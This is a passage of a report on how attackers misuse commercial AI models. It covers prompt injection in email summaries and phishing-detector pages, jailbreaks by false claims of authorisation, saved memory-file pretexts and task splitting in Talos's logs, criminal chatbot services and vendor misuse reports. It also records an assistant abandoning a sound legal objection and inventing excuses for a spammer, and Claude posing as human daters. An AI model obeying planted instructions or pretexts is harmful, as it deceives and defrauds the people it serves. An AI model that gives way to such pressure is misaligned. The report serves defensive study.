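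*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) reported a very similar finding from an unnamed researcher. Figueroa manages 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who report flaws in AI systems. When a recipient clicked the button to summarise an email, Gemini added a warning that their Gmail password had been compromised and gave a phone number to call. Gemini repeated the attacker's wording, whereas Bing Chat had composed its own. According to Figueroa, the technique still worked despite mitigations Google had introduced after earlier reports. He rated the risk as moderate, because an attacker could send the email in bulk but each victim would have to make the call.

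Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* repeated the test and got Gemini to include a link to a phishing site. This makes it less likely that the original demonstration succeeded by chance, but neither report gives a success rate.

This time, Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of attackers using the method, according to TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025). Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists several layers of protection for Gemini, including classifiers that look for injected instructions, the removal of suspicious links and requests for the user's confirmation. Removing links would not stop the warning Figueroa described, which asked the victim to phone a number, so the classifiers or the model itself would have to catch it.

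By April 2026, Google no longer called the behaviour intended. Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." On that view, Google can make false warnings harder to produce but can't promise that it has fixed the flaw.

### Phishing sites that fool the model checking them

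Companies have begun to use language models to detect phishing sites. The model receives the page's code, a screenshot and the web address, all of which the attacker controls. The attacker wants the model to wrongly judge the site safe. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) measured how often text planted in the page could make the model fail.

Koide and colleagues built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They inserted each of 25 messages at each of eight places in the code, which gave 2,000 pages. Without the messages, all four models identified every page as phishing in five rounds of testing, so the messages almost certainly caused the later failures. The researchers then added messages to 25 real phishing pages, and in another test put them only in the web address.

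| Attack success rate | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation pages, short instructions to the model | 39.9% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 64.7% |
| Imitation pages, detailed instructions | 10.1% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 55.4% |
| Real phishing pages, short instructions | 52.0% | 70.2% | 77.8% | 67.1% |
| Real phishing pages, detailed instructions | 20.9% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 45.3% |
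| Web address only, short instructions | 20.0% | 33.5% | 22.0% | 0.0% |

Koide and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the model failed to return a clear verdict of phishing, so these figures include refusals and answers in the wrong format as well as phishing sites that the model called safe. Some messages were written to cause such failures, for example by including violent requests to trigger the model's safety training. A refusal helps an attacker if the security software lets a page through when it gets no verdict, but it does not give a visitor false reassurance.

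The most effective messages falsely claimed that the page was part of a university course, a research project or security training. With short instructions, such messages succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. The false security trainer described earlier used the same story to get a model to write a phishing email, and here it helps a phishing site pass inspection. A real training exercise may contain the same words, but the model should give them no weight because anyone can write them on a page.

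Text that visitors could not see generally worked better than text the browser displayed. Faint or tiny visible text worked better against models with good image recognition, because weaker models could not read it. Improving a model's image recognition to help it spot forged logos may therefore also expose it to more hidden instructions.

Detailed instructions cut GPT-5's failures on the imitation pages by three quarters but made Grok 4 Fast fail more often. On the real pages they helped every model. So a developer can't assume a prompt that protects one model will protect another, or even the same model on different pages. The researchers' own set of defences reduced GPT-5's failure rate on the imitation pages to 0.3% but left Llama 4's at 61.7%.

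GPT-5's higher rate on the real pages doesn't necessarily mean that real sites are harder to judge. That test used only three types of message, including the pretexts and the attempts to assign the model a new role, which had been among the most effective. In other ways, the study made the attack harder. The imitation sites had addresses made of random letters, which should have looked suspicious, and the messages were fixed in advance, whereas a criminal could keep rewriting a message until it worked.

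Many phishing detectors break the job into smaller questions, such as which brand a page imitates. In 40 tests of that question, GPT-5 failed 12.5% of the time. In some successful attacks, the answer was an invented organisation named in the planted text. A wrong brand can mislead the rest of the system even if its final step works properly.

The study covers an easier case for defenders in one respect, because testers can check whether a verdict on a phishing page is correct. A summary of forty emails is harder to check, and a user who reads it instead of the emails is unlikely to notice an extra line.

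### Hidden instructions found in circulation

On 7 October 2026 the email security company Barracuda reported a phishing campaign with hidden instructions for AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a sample that looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. The message included the password for a protected attachment, and opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malware. If the recipient ignored the email, the hidden text could lead their assistant to describe it as legitimate or urgent.

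This is good evidence that attackers are trying the technique, but it does little to show that the technique works. Barracuda did not state how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no case in which an assistant followed the instructions or a recipient lost anything as a result. The attackers did not depend on the injection, since the attachment could fool a person without it. Adding hidden text to an email takes almost no effort, so they would have reason to include it even if it rarely worked.

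Barracuda gave two other examples that it described as real. In one, hidden text in an invoice email instructed the assistant to add a false priority task changing a supplier's payment details. In the other, a job applicant's CV contained an instruction to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. Barracuda doesn't say what happened in either case. Help Net Security's *How attackers poison AI tools and defenses* also reports that researchers have detected attackers targeting assistants through email, but it explains the attack with a hypothetical scenario.

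Attackers can also misuse an office assistant without an injection. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes attackers who have already broken into an employee's account. They ask Microsoft's Copilot to explain who works with whom, then have it draft an email to the chief executive in the employee's writing style. Copilot has no sign that someone else is using the account. Because the attackers type the requests themselves, removing hidden text from incoming email would not prevent this.

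False content may also be harder to investigate than the other uses of indirect injection. Brodt and colleagues list attacks that steal data, stream video of the user or run programs on the victim's computer. Those attacks often leave a record, such as a connection to the attacker's server or a command that no employee gave. A false line in a summary may leave none if the assistant does not save its answers. If a clerk changes a supplier's bank details because of that line, they will remember reading that the supplier had asked for the change. An investigator who opens the original email will find only the ordinary visible message unless they also check the email's code.

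## What attackers have been observed doing with commercial models

Attackers who type their own requests often leave a transcript, whereas instructions hidden in an email may leave investigators little to find. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save records of their sessions on the user's computer, and some criminals have left those records where strangers could read them. Model companies can also examine the accounts they ban.

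### Prompt logs from attackers' computers

In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published a study of a large collection of these logs. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that the attackers had exposed the logs online by mistake and had mostly used closed models. Some attackers seemed to be using stolen company accounts instead of paying for their own.

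Talos sorted the activity into three groups. Some attackers used a model as a software engineer to write malicious code. Others used one to expand a criminal business, such as a cryptocurrency scam. Many more looked for security flaws, either to exploit them or to claim a bug bounty, the reward a company pays for reporting flaws in its systems. In every group, skilled attackers got far more from the models than novices, who could produce working tools but struggled to fix or improve them.

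Talos found that most of the time the attacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding, whereas the laboratory tests described earlier used ciphers, role-play and automated rewording to get past guardrails.

One of the most common pretexts was that the attackers owned the server or website, and in many cases they faced no request for proof. Another was that the work was part of a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag contest, in which competitors break into systems built for the purpose. One Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly told an assistant that it was taking part in such a contest. The targets appeared to be live services, including platforms that stream surveillance cameras, and the assistant found recordings, some almost a day long, that anyone could open without an account.

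Other attackers saved a pretext in the memory or instruction file that many assistants read at the start of each session, so that it applied to every later conversation. One fraudster, probably a Russian speaker, saved a note in which he claimed to be a professional security tester whose targets had all been approved in advance. In it he also told the model not to refuse or to question his intentions. His main project was a chatbot for cheating people out of cryptocurrency, with instructions never to reveal that it was an AI.

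Talos also found task splitting, which Glukhov and colleagues had described in theory. The clearest case was Hephaestus, a toolkit that divided a break-in among more than a dozen AI agents. No agent had the full objective, and their instructions used neutral verbs instead of openly hostile ones. Its operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that any model had refused. Task splitting can therefore work in practice, but the logs can't be used to estimate how common it is.

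### The bulk-mail operator

In the most revealing conversation, which ran over five sessions, an experienced bulk mailer had a model build and run a system to email tens of millions of addresses. He called this "scrubbing" a list, but companies that clean mailing lists normally use a validation service. His system sent a real message to each address and treated successful delivery as proof that somebody still had the mailbox. Addresses that passed became more valuable for later campaigns.

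The message looked like a routine notice about a change to the privacy policy of Tubely, a website. Its subject line rotated among five versions, including one with the recipient's first name and one requiring action by a deadline. An invisible image in each message recorded whether the recipient opened it.

The operator then asked the model whether this was legal. Its first answer was good. It distinguished between a company cleaning its own subscriber list and a company writing to strangers, and pointed out that one of his lists contained BigBasket customers, who had never signed up to Tubely. A subject line about "your account" implied a relationship that might not exist. The model called the plan "cold outreach dressed as transactional mail" and "phishing-adjacent".

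When the operator disputed the law, the model conceded some points but kept its main objection, that American law still prohibits deceptive headers. He then claimed, without evidence, that Tubely had once had about 50 million users and that these were their addresses. The model reversed its assessment, concluding that the recipients "are Tubely users", that the subject lines were accurate and that "the ethical question evaporates".

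The model also generated an excuse that the operator had not thought of. Names such as "bigbasket" and "flappy_bird" suggested that the lists came from other companies. The model treated the names as labels that an internal team had probably given to batches of exported data. But the operator had elsewhere described the lists as separate audiences, including 20 million BigBasket shoppers.

Talos searched for the site's history and found complaints from 2009 to 2011 that Tubely had asked new members for their email passwords, then sent invitations to everyone in their address books. The company that people linked to the site in those years was also named in its current registration. Even if the 50 million addresses did come from Tubely, many of their owners may never have joined.

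The operator used a pretext to jailbreak a model that had already identified the problem. The conversation contained strong evidence of deception, including the names of the lists, which a model given only a finished notice would not have had. The model still gave more weight to the operator's latest claim. A guardrail that required proof of where the addresses came from, rather than just a plausible explanation, would have stopped him.

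The operator got less than he hoped for. The system's email signatures, which let a receiving company check that a message comes from the domain it names, failed throughout the logged period, and Gmail began to limit the mail. He doubted a report that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived. The model spent much of its time repairing faults it had introduced.

He also had the model write a four-message campaign for a mobile game. The drafts exploited a political rivalry in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and claimed without basis that 12,000 people were already taking part. The logs show that the model wrote these messages, but not whether anyone received them.

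### Refusals that came too late, and some that held

Another attacker wanted software for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which take a website offline by flooding it with traffic from many machines. He claimed to be testing protection he had built for his home network. The model responded with some questions about the target and then wrote the tools.

His purpose became obvious only in later requests, when he complained that his "bots" were not connecting properly and mentioned Android televisions. He seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. The model began to object, and its objections grew stronger as he insisted that the televisions were his own virtual machines. By then he had the basic tools, but the refusals still hindered him because he understood little of the code and needed the model's help with every fault.

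The most incriminating evidence appeared only after the model had provided the tool, too late to affect its decision. Refusing every request for a traffic-testing tool would have stopped him at the first message, but it would also have turned away engineers who test their own sites.

In the logs, one model refused to help a would-be bug hunter on the grounds that testing a company's systems without authorisation is illegal, and requested a link to the company's bounty programme or a written agreement. Another refused to attack a working website without written permission. The same operator, who wrote in Brazilian Portuguese, also asked for a fake personnel form to collect login details, and the model identified its purpose and declined. In other sessions, however, he got help with password attacks by briefly claiming to own the site or server. One of these attacks tried about 1.9 million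 passwords, none of which worked.

Talos concludes that guardrails "did not provide much protection", which is a little harsher than its own cases suggest. Refusals delayed some attackers considerably. One Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time arguing with a model about attacks on apps inside the messaging service Telegram, then gave up and switched to a model without guardrails.

The logs also include an apparently honest researcher working within the written rules of a real bounty programme. He catalogued more than 40 findings with the model's help, which it gave without objection. His requests resembled the attackers' because they all wanted to find ways into other people's systems. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to serve people who do this for a living.

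### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Talos described individual cases, while *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) counts what attackers did across 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

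The most common family of techniques, found in 574 accounts (69%), was developing capabilities, which means preparing tools before an attack. Nearly all of those accounts were used to develop malware. The users of 64.7% of accounts also wanted to disguise files or code. Far fewer attackers used Claude for work inside a network they had already entered. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) were used to help move from one compromised machine to another.

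Eighty percent of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands as well as write them. Anthropic gave accounts that used only the chat window about the same risk scores as those that used the agent.

These percentages cover only some of the accounts Anthropic banned, because Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to match to the catalogue. Somebody who asked for one phishing email and left would leave less detail than somebody who spent weeks building malware, and so would be less likely to be included. Anthropic also banned these accounts for breaking its cyber rules, so people who wrote only scam letters or propaganda may be missing. The 69% therefore can't be read as the share of all malicious users who want malware.

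From the first half of the year to the second, phishing fell by 8.6% and developing capabilities fell by 12%. Looking up the accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%, and automated theft of data rose by 6.2%. The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% to 56%.

Guru and colleagues read this as a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk. Better detection could also explain why phishing makes up a smaller part of the sample. If Anthropic became better at catching people who break into networks, phishing's share would fall even if criminals were asking for as many phishing emails as before. Some criminals may also have switched to other companies' models for phishing.

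Counting accounts also doesn't measure how much phishing each one does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage group that automated most of its phishing. Claude helped the group research and register web domains, set up the servers, send the emails and watch for victims. The human operators mainly stepped in to adjust the instructions. A group like this can send far more phishing emails than many amateurs who each ask for one.

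### Propaganda written with Claude

The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Nine of them tried to influence public opinion, and the one that published the most was a commercial operation.

Anthropic traced a network that ran about 70 websites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms, with invented journalists and a matching X account for each. They published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some from scratch and produced others by rewriting real journalists' work. More than 250 fake commenters on X promoted the articles.

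The agency's software requested each article in a fixed format, with exact character limits and several links to the site's other pages, to raise the sites' search rankings. It sometimes requested rewrites of the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

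Most of the articles Anthropic found drew little visible response. The company writes that it stopped the network early, before it could build a real audience. That explanation is only partly convincing, because by the report's own dates the network was still active at least eleven weeks after the three-minute burst and had time to publish thousands of articles.

In Malaysia, a platform linked to an Istanbul technology company combined census data with millions of voter records to target each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies. It used about a thousand fake X accounts, a false news site and invented intelligence dossiers about an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Its operator also used Claude Code to build the dashboards that controlled the accounts.

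Claude refused some of this work, in one case after identifying a dossier as material for political defamation. The operator negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability. Heiding and colleagues had similarly left the word "phishing" out of their requests. If milder wording can get the same false dossier written, the guardrail is responding more to vocabulary than to harm.

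The platform's dashboards recorded millions of views for one government official, but Anthropic could not check the figure. The company selling the service had an incentive to show its clients large numbers, and one request was for a million artificial views.

In the operation with the widest reach of the nine, a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to write scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station. Investigators at the project All Eyes on Wagner had found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017. The operator told Claude to include arguments for Russia and against France, and to avoid formatting habits that reveal machine-written text.

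Much of the work was office administration. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It also drafted a scoring system for deciding which journalists to keep. When Claude flagged the political element in the scores, the operator gave that element a neutral label and continued.

Claude refused the most dangerous request, which was to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator switched to claims from anonymous sources and still got propaganda, but without the names, which may have spared somebody an arrest or worse. A count of operations that got past the guardrails would not show this difference.

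Two smaller cases show how little labour such work now needs. A man in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts and used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request false stories, headlines and image descriptions in fixed batches. He generated at least 300 stories and 1,500 headlines supporting a party that had lost power. In Kenya, an operator ordered political tweets 50 at a time and asked that they look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. The operator used the same template to advertise shops.

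### A network of false dating apps

An app studio in China used Claude to defraud people through conversation. It ran more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

Claude played about three quarters of the profiles available to users. The rest were real people whom the studio paid for each message, video call or social media follow, mainly to reassure users who had become suspicious. Another company's model suggested replies for them to tap. Users had a limited number of messages and matches and paid for more. Anthropic doesn't say how much they spent.

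The studio's system prompt looked like an ordinary request for a role-playing companion. It instructed the model never to admit to being automated, but nothing in a conversation showed that the app was charging people who believed they were talking to a human. In the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude stayed in character almost every time.

In a few of them, the model's reasoning identified the harm, for example when a user revealed a serious illness, but the model still answered a real person in character. Squire found the same failure in simulated furniture sales, where sellers recognised a likely scam and took the money anyway.

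### OpenAI's and Google's reports

In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America. The centre recruited local researchers, who seem not to have known who employed them, and much of what it published was their own work.

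Antoniuk adds that the operators had ChatGPT write scripts for audio clips and forge documents to pass off as leaks. Some of their false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the highest level it has disrupted. But the operators mainly used the models to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not observe them using the models to write campaign material.

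Those reports helped investigators connect Russia with campaigns nobody had previously attributed to it, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026). They are not very reliable about results, because people tend to exaggerate their own success when they write to their bosses. The fact-checks and denials are better evidence of results because other people produced them.

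The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk writes that about a dozen publications ran nearly 100 of them, one of which had close to two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. The articles had better prospects than the comments because the publications already had readers.

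Anthropic measures the reach of an operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to 6. OpenAI's Category 5 appears to be on the same scale.

| Operation | What the model produced | Where the content appeared | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Tweets in batches of 50 | One social media platform | 1 |
| French-run news network | At least 8,913 articles | Its own sites and X accounts | 2 |
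| Malaysian platform | Rewritten news, false dossiers, control software | Its own news site and X accounts | 2 |
| Bangladeshi false news | At least 300 stories and 1,500 headlines | Videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | 3 |
| Central African radio | Scripts, posts, contracts, forged documents | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | 4 |
| Russian research centre in Latin America | Mostly internal reports, some fake leaks and scripts | Online, with fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

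The operation with the most articles is near the bottom, while the one at the top used its model mainly for paperwork. The categories measure how far content travelled, so even an operation rated 5 may have had little effect on opinion. The ratings suggest that an existing audience matters more than the amount of text, as the radio station had been broadcasting for years before anybody used Claude to write for it.

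When OpenAI published an early set of cases, Ben Nimmo, then an investigator at the company, said that without distribution systems that seem credible, "you're going to struggle getting it across" (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI's later reports are mostly consistent with this. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an elaborate fake institute, supposedly based in Israel, that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and flattered Russia, but seems to have reached relatively small audiences. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that attackers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use several companies' models in one operation.

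Google's recent reports focus instead on attackers' use of AI agents. September's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, and in November Google announced that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". According to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, attackers used to ask chatbots for research and help with faults, but now hand whole stages of an attack to AI agents, which make some of the decisions.

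OpenAI, by contrast, was struck by how closely its two October cases resembled operations from before AI. Both descriptions can be right. An agent can scan a network, try a password and move on without waiting for anybody, which removes much of the human labour from a break-in. A propagandist still needs people to read and believe what the agent writes, and writing faster doesn't ensure that they will.

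### What the records leave out

The model companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Readers can't learn how an ordinary fraudster uses an assistant from a report about spies and missile engineers. The companies also publish only the misuse they caught, and a case that ends in a ban makes the company that imposed it look good.

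The finding that propaganda rarely reached real people also needs caution, because Anthropic can observe an operation while somebody is writing the material but cannot directly see what happens to the content once it leaves Claude. For that, it depends on public sources and other companies. Some operations also had small audiences because Anthropic shut them down before they grew. Still, OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about most of its cases, and the operations that reached more people relied on state broadcasters, established publications or paid staff.

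The companies reporting on these attacks have different commercial interests. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits from advising people not to trust the models' guardrails. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces the threat and promotes Google's defence against it on the same page. Model companies benefit if their safeguards appear effective, although Anthropic's report includes several embarrassing failures.

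Another problem with the logs that Talos studied is that they came from attackers careless enough to expose them. Talos could not have found logs from more careful attackers, who might use subtler techniques or might also find that a plain lie is enough.

Success itself may also affect what ends up in the collection. An attacker whom the model refuses may leave after a few messages, while one who gets help may work for weeks and leave a long trail. Suppose that a share a of attackers get past the guardrails and leave m sessions each, while the others leave k sessions each. If every session is equally likely to come to light, the share of recovered sessions that belong to successful attackers is

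a × m / (a × m + (1 − a) × k)

As a hypothetical example, if 10% of attackers succeed and leave 50 sessions each, while the other 90% leave two each, the successful attackers account for about 74% of the sessions. Guardrails that stop nine attackers in ten could therefore look nearly useless in recovered logs.

No company publishes a count of refused attempts, which would settle much of this. Anthropic does report a refusal rate for one Iranian actor, who used free accounts to build malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests. It did less well when he divided the work into small web-development jobs and spread them over later sessions, and he obtained fake login pages and a program that recorded what his victims typed.

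Nine in ten is a better result than the Talos study would suggest, but it covers only one person, and only the requests that no honest user would make. He could also keep trying. If each such request had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, seven attempts would give him a better than even chance of getting at least one through.

### Prompt injection or ordinary lying

By the definition used here, most of the Talos cases are jailbreaks, because a false claim led the model to do something its guardrails should have prevented. But the deception wasn't technical. The bulk mailer's story about 50 million former users might have worked on a new employee, and the man with the televisions told the kind of lie people tell locksmiths. A filter that detects ciphers or strange strings of characters would not have caught any of these lies.

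The saved permissions are closer to an attack on the software itself, since an employee doesn't start each day with a note in their own files that lists every target as approved. Attackers who split up a task don't have to lie, because each small request can be what it appears to be and they just leave out the purpose.

Much of the propaganda may not have involved any injection. Anthropic reports no pretext or refusal for the French news network, whose software asked Claude to rewrite articles in a given style and length. Newspapers and marketing firms routinely make such requests, so the agency may not have needed to deceive the model, although it did deceive its readers about who was writing to them. The Kenyan operator's template was even more clearly dual-use, because it promoted both a politician and a shop.

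The dating apps are also an unusual case, because the studio that developed them wrote the system prompt and Claude followed it. The studio broke Anthropic's rules and deceived its own customers. This is closer to the covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues built than to the pupil who tricked a school's homework assistant.

The September report describes a clear indirect injection. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated software-testing system, and the system revealed its passwords and access keys. He then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. He wanted access to other people's accounts and to an unreleased model, which he never got.

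Stolen keys still help attackers obtain malicious content, because requests made with them appear to come from the rightful owner. Account monitoring works best when one person uses an account in a consistent way. A thief whose requests are mixed with a company's traffic is harder to spot, and banning the account cuts off the company too.

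## Criminal AI services, open-weight models and the amount of machine-written abuse

Even if every commercial assistant refused every criminal request, a fraudster could still download an open-weight model or pay somebody who had already found a way past a company's guardrails. How much those guardrails achieve therefore depends on how good the alternatives are and what they cost.

### The first criminal AI services

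Sellers were advertising AI tools to criminals within five months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic survey of this trade. It covered 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, of which 25 were for AI services and advertised 14 different products. It also covered 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can publish a chatbot that runs on another company's model. Of these 212 products and projects, 93% offered malicious code, 42% phishing emails and 17% scam websites.

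The researchers bought or got free samples of nine of the 14 products. They then examined the code and network traffic to find out which models the products used.

| Product | Price | Model behind it | State in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Working |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | Website closed |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | Apparently GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | Website closed |
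| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | Stopped when OpenAI retired the model |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | Stopped when OpenAI retired the model |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Apparently an open-weight Llama 2 model without guardrails | Working |

Most of these sellers resold OpenAI's models. When OpenAI retired the two Davinci models in January 2024, it shut down part of the criminal market without having to identify any sellers, at least until they moved to another model.

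The free projects relied on jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues collected 182 jailbreak prompts from them. The projects' owners had left most of these prompts visible, and the researchers used prompt injection to extract the hidden ones.

Lin and colleagues note that even the most expensive AI service, at $199 a month, cost half as much as a piece of ready-made malware priced at $399. But the malware is a finished program, while a subscriber to the AI service still has to get working code out of it.

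Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, the best-known product, and for FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, but never received access. Other customers complained on forums that WormGPT had cheated them too. Its two cryptocurrency addresses still received $28,325 in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) dates WormGPT's closure to 8 August, the day a journalist identified its creator. If that date is right, some customers paid for a product that no longer existed. The income is good evidence of demand for a criminal chatbot, but it is not good evidence that the chatbot helped anyone commit a crime.

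The popularity of the free projects is also hard to interpret. The malicious projects on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary ones. Lin and colleagues first looked for projects with text unsuitable for the workplace, then counted a project as malicious if it gave a valid answer to a malicious prompt at least once in three tries. Many visitors may therefore have used these projects for sexual role-play, even though the chatbots would also have written malware.

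### WormGPT becomes a brand

The original WormGPT ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021. After the service closed, other sellers reused the name. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, got access to two later versions through Telegram. When asked, both wrote phishing emails and code for stealing passwords.

Simonovich then used jailbreaks to find out what the products were. Responses from the version advertised in February 2025 identified it as Grok, xAI's commercial model, with a system prompt containing instructions to ignore Grok's guardrails. The seller later added a rule against revealing the system prompt, but Simonovich extracted the revised prompt too.

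The other version, from October 2024, had a system prompt instructing it not to answer like "the standard Mixtral model". Mixtral is an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. A seller would have little reason to mention Mixtral in a hidden prompt unless the product used it, although a model's account of which model it is can be wrong and is weak evidence on its own. Simonovich thinks the seller may also have trained the model further on criminal material.

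*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes a forum post by people claiming to be the developers of one such product. They complained about press coverage and wrote that anyone could get equal or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT with a well-known technique.

### The trade in jailbreaks and accounts

Hughes and colleagues studied the customers' side of the market using an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They selected 97,895 AI-related discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025 and read about 3,200 of them closely. They later added material up to July 2026.

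Forum members often talked about criminal chatbots but rarely described doing anything useful with them. Many posts were requests for free access. Interest faded from early 2024, and members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models instead. By the end of that year, they complained that jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. However, many considered DeepSeek's guardrails lighter than those of American models.

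The jailbreaks that members shared in 2026 were more elaborate. In one, a more compliant model began an answer and a stronger model continued it. This exploits the shallow refusal that Qi and colleagues measured in the laboratory.

Some members switched to open-weight models they could run offline. A jailbreak for a downloaded model keeps working because no company can update the model. But members found that these models were slow, needed powerful hardware and were much less capable. Other members bought access to commercial models from resellers or asked for help evading bans. By 2026 many offers of access were scams in which the seller took payment for a Claude subscription that did not exist.

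Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails add enough cost and delay to discourage novices and make large-scale abuse harder. They infer this from complaints on open forums, but criminals with a reliable method have good reason to keep quiet. They reply that earlier criminal innovations soon led to a trade in tools and guides, and that they found little sign of one here. This argument is reasonable for ordinary forum members, but it does not cover closed groups or governments.

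The forum findings seem to conflict with the logs that Talos recovered, in which a plain lie was often enough. The results probably differ because people were asking for different things. Forum members wanted one prompt that would unlock everything, which a company can block once it becomes popular. The attackers in the logs mostly made dual-use requests, which are harder to block.

### Storm-2139

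Other criminals sold access to hosted models through accounts belonging to someone else. In December 2024 Microsoft filed a lawsuit in a federal court in Virginia against a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the group collected customers' exposed login credentials from public sites and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Azure OpenAI, which gives Microsoft's business customers access to OpenAI's models.

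Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reports that the group bypassed the guardrails and sold access to the accounts, with detailed instructions for making prohibited content. Customers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* adds that the complaint covers images depicting misogyny, and that the defendants used OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. Microsoft kept the images and prompts out of its court filings to stop them spreading further.

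In February 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name four people it considers the main developers of the tools: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. The Record reports that Microsoft also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names. These are allegations in a civil suit that had not reached a judgment when Microsoft named the defendants.

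The case suggests that criminals valued hosted models enough to steal accounts and build tools for getting round the guardrails.

### Estimating how much spam a model wrote

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago studied how much machine-written material reaches the public, which market studies can't show. They worked with Barracuda, whose filters had caught hundreds of thousands of malicious emails. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025 models generated 51% of the spam. The share was about 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to get money or information.

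The researchers used detectors, programs that judge from an email's wording whether a model wrote it. Nobody can check most of those judgements, because spammers do not disclose how they write. The researchers therefore estimated the false positive rate by running the detectors on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written, and counting any flagged emails as errors. They also generated emails with a model to test how many the detectors would catch.

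In general, if a detector flags a share F of all emails, correctly flags a share t of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share e of the human ones, the true machine-written share is

(F − e) / (t − e)

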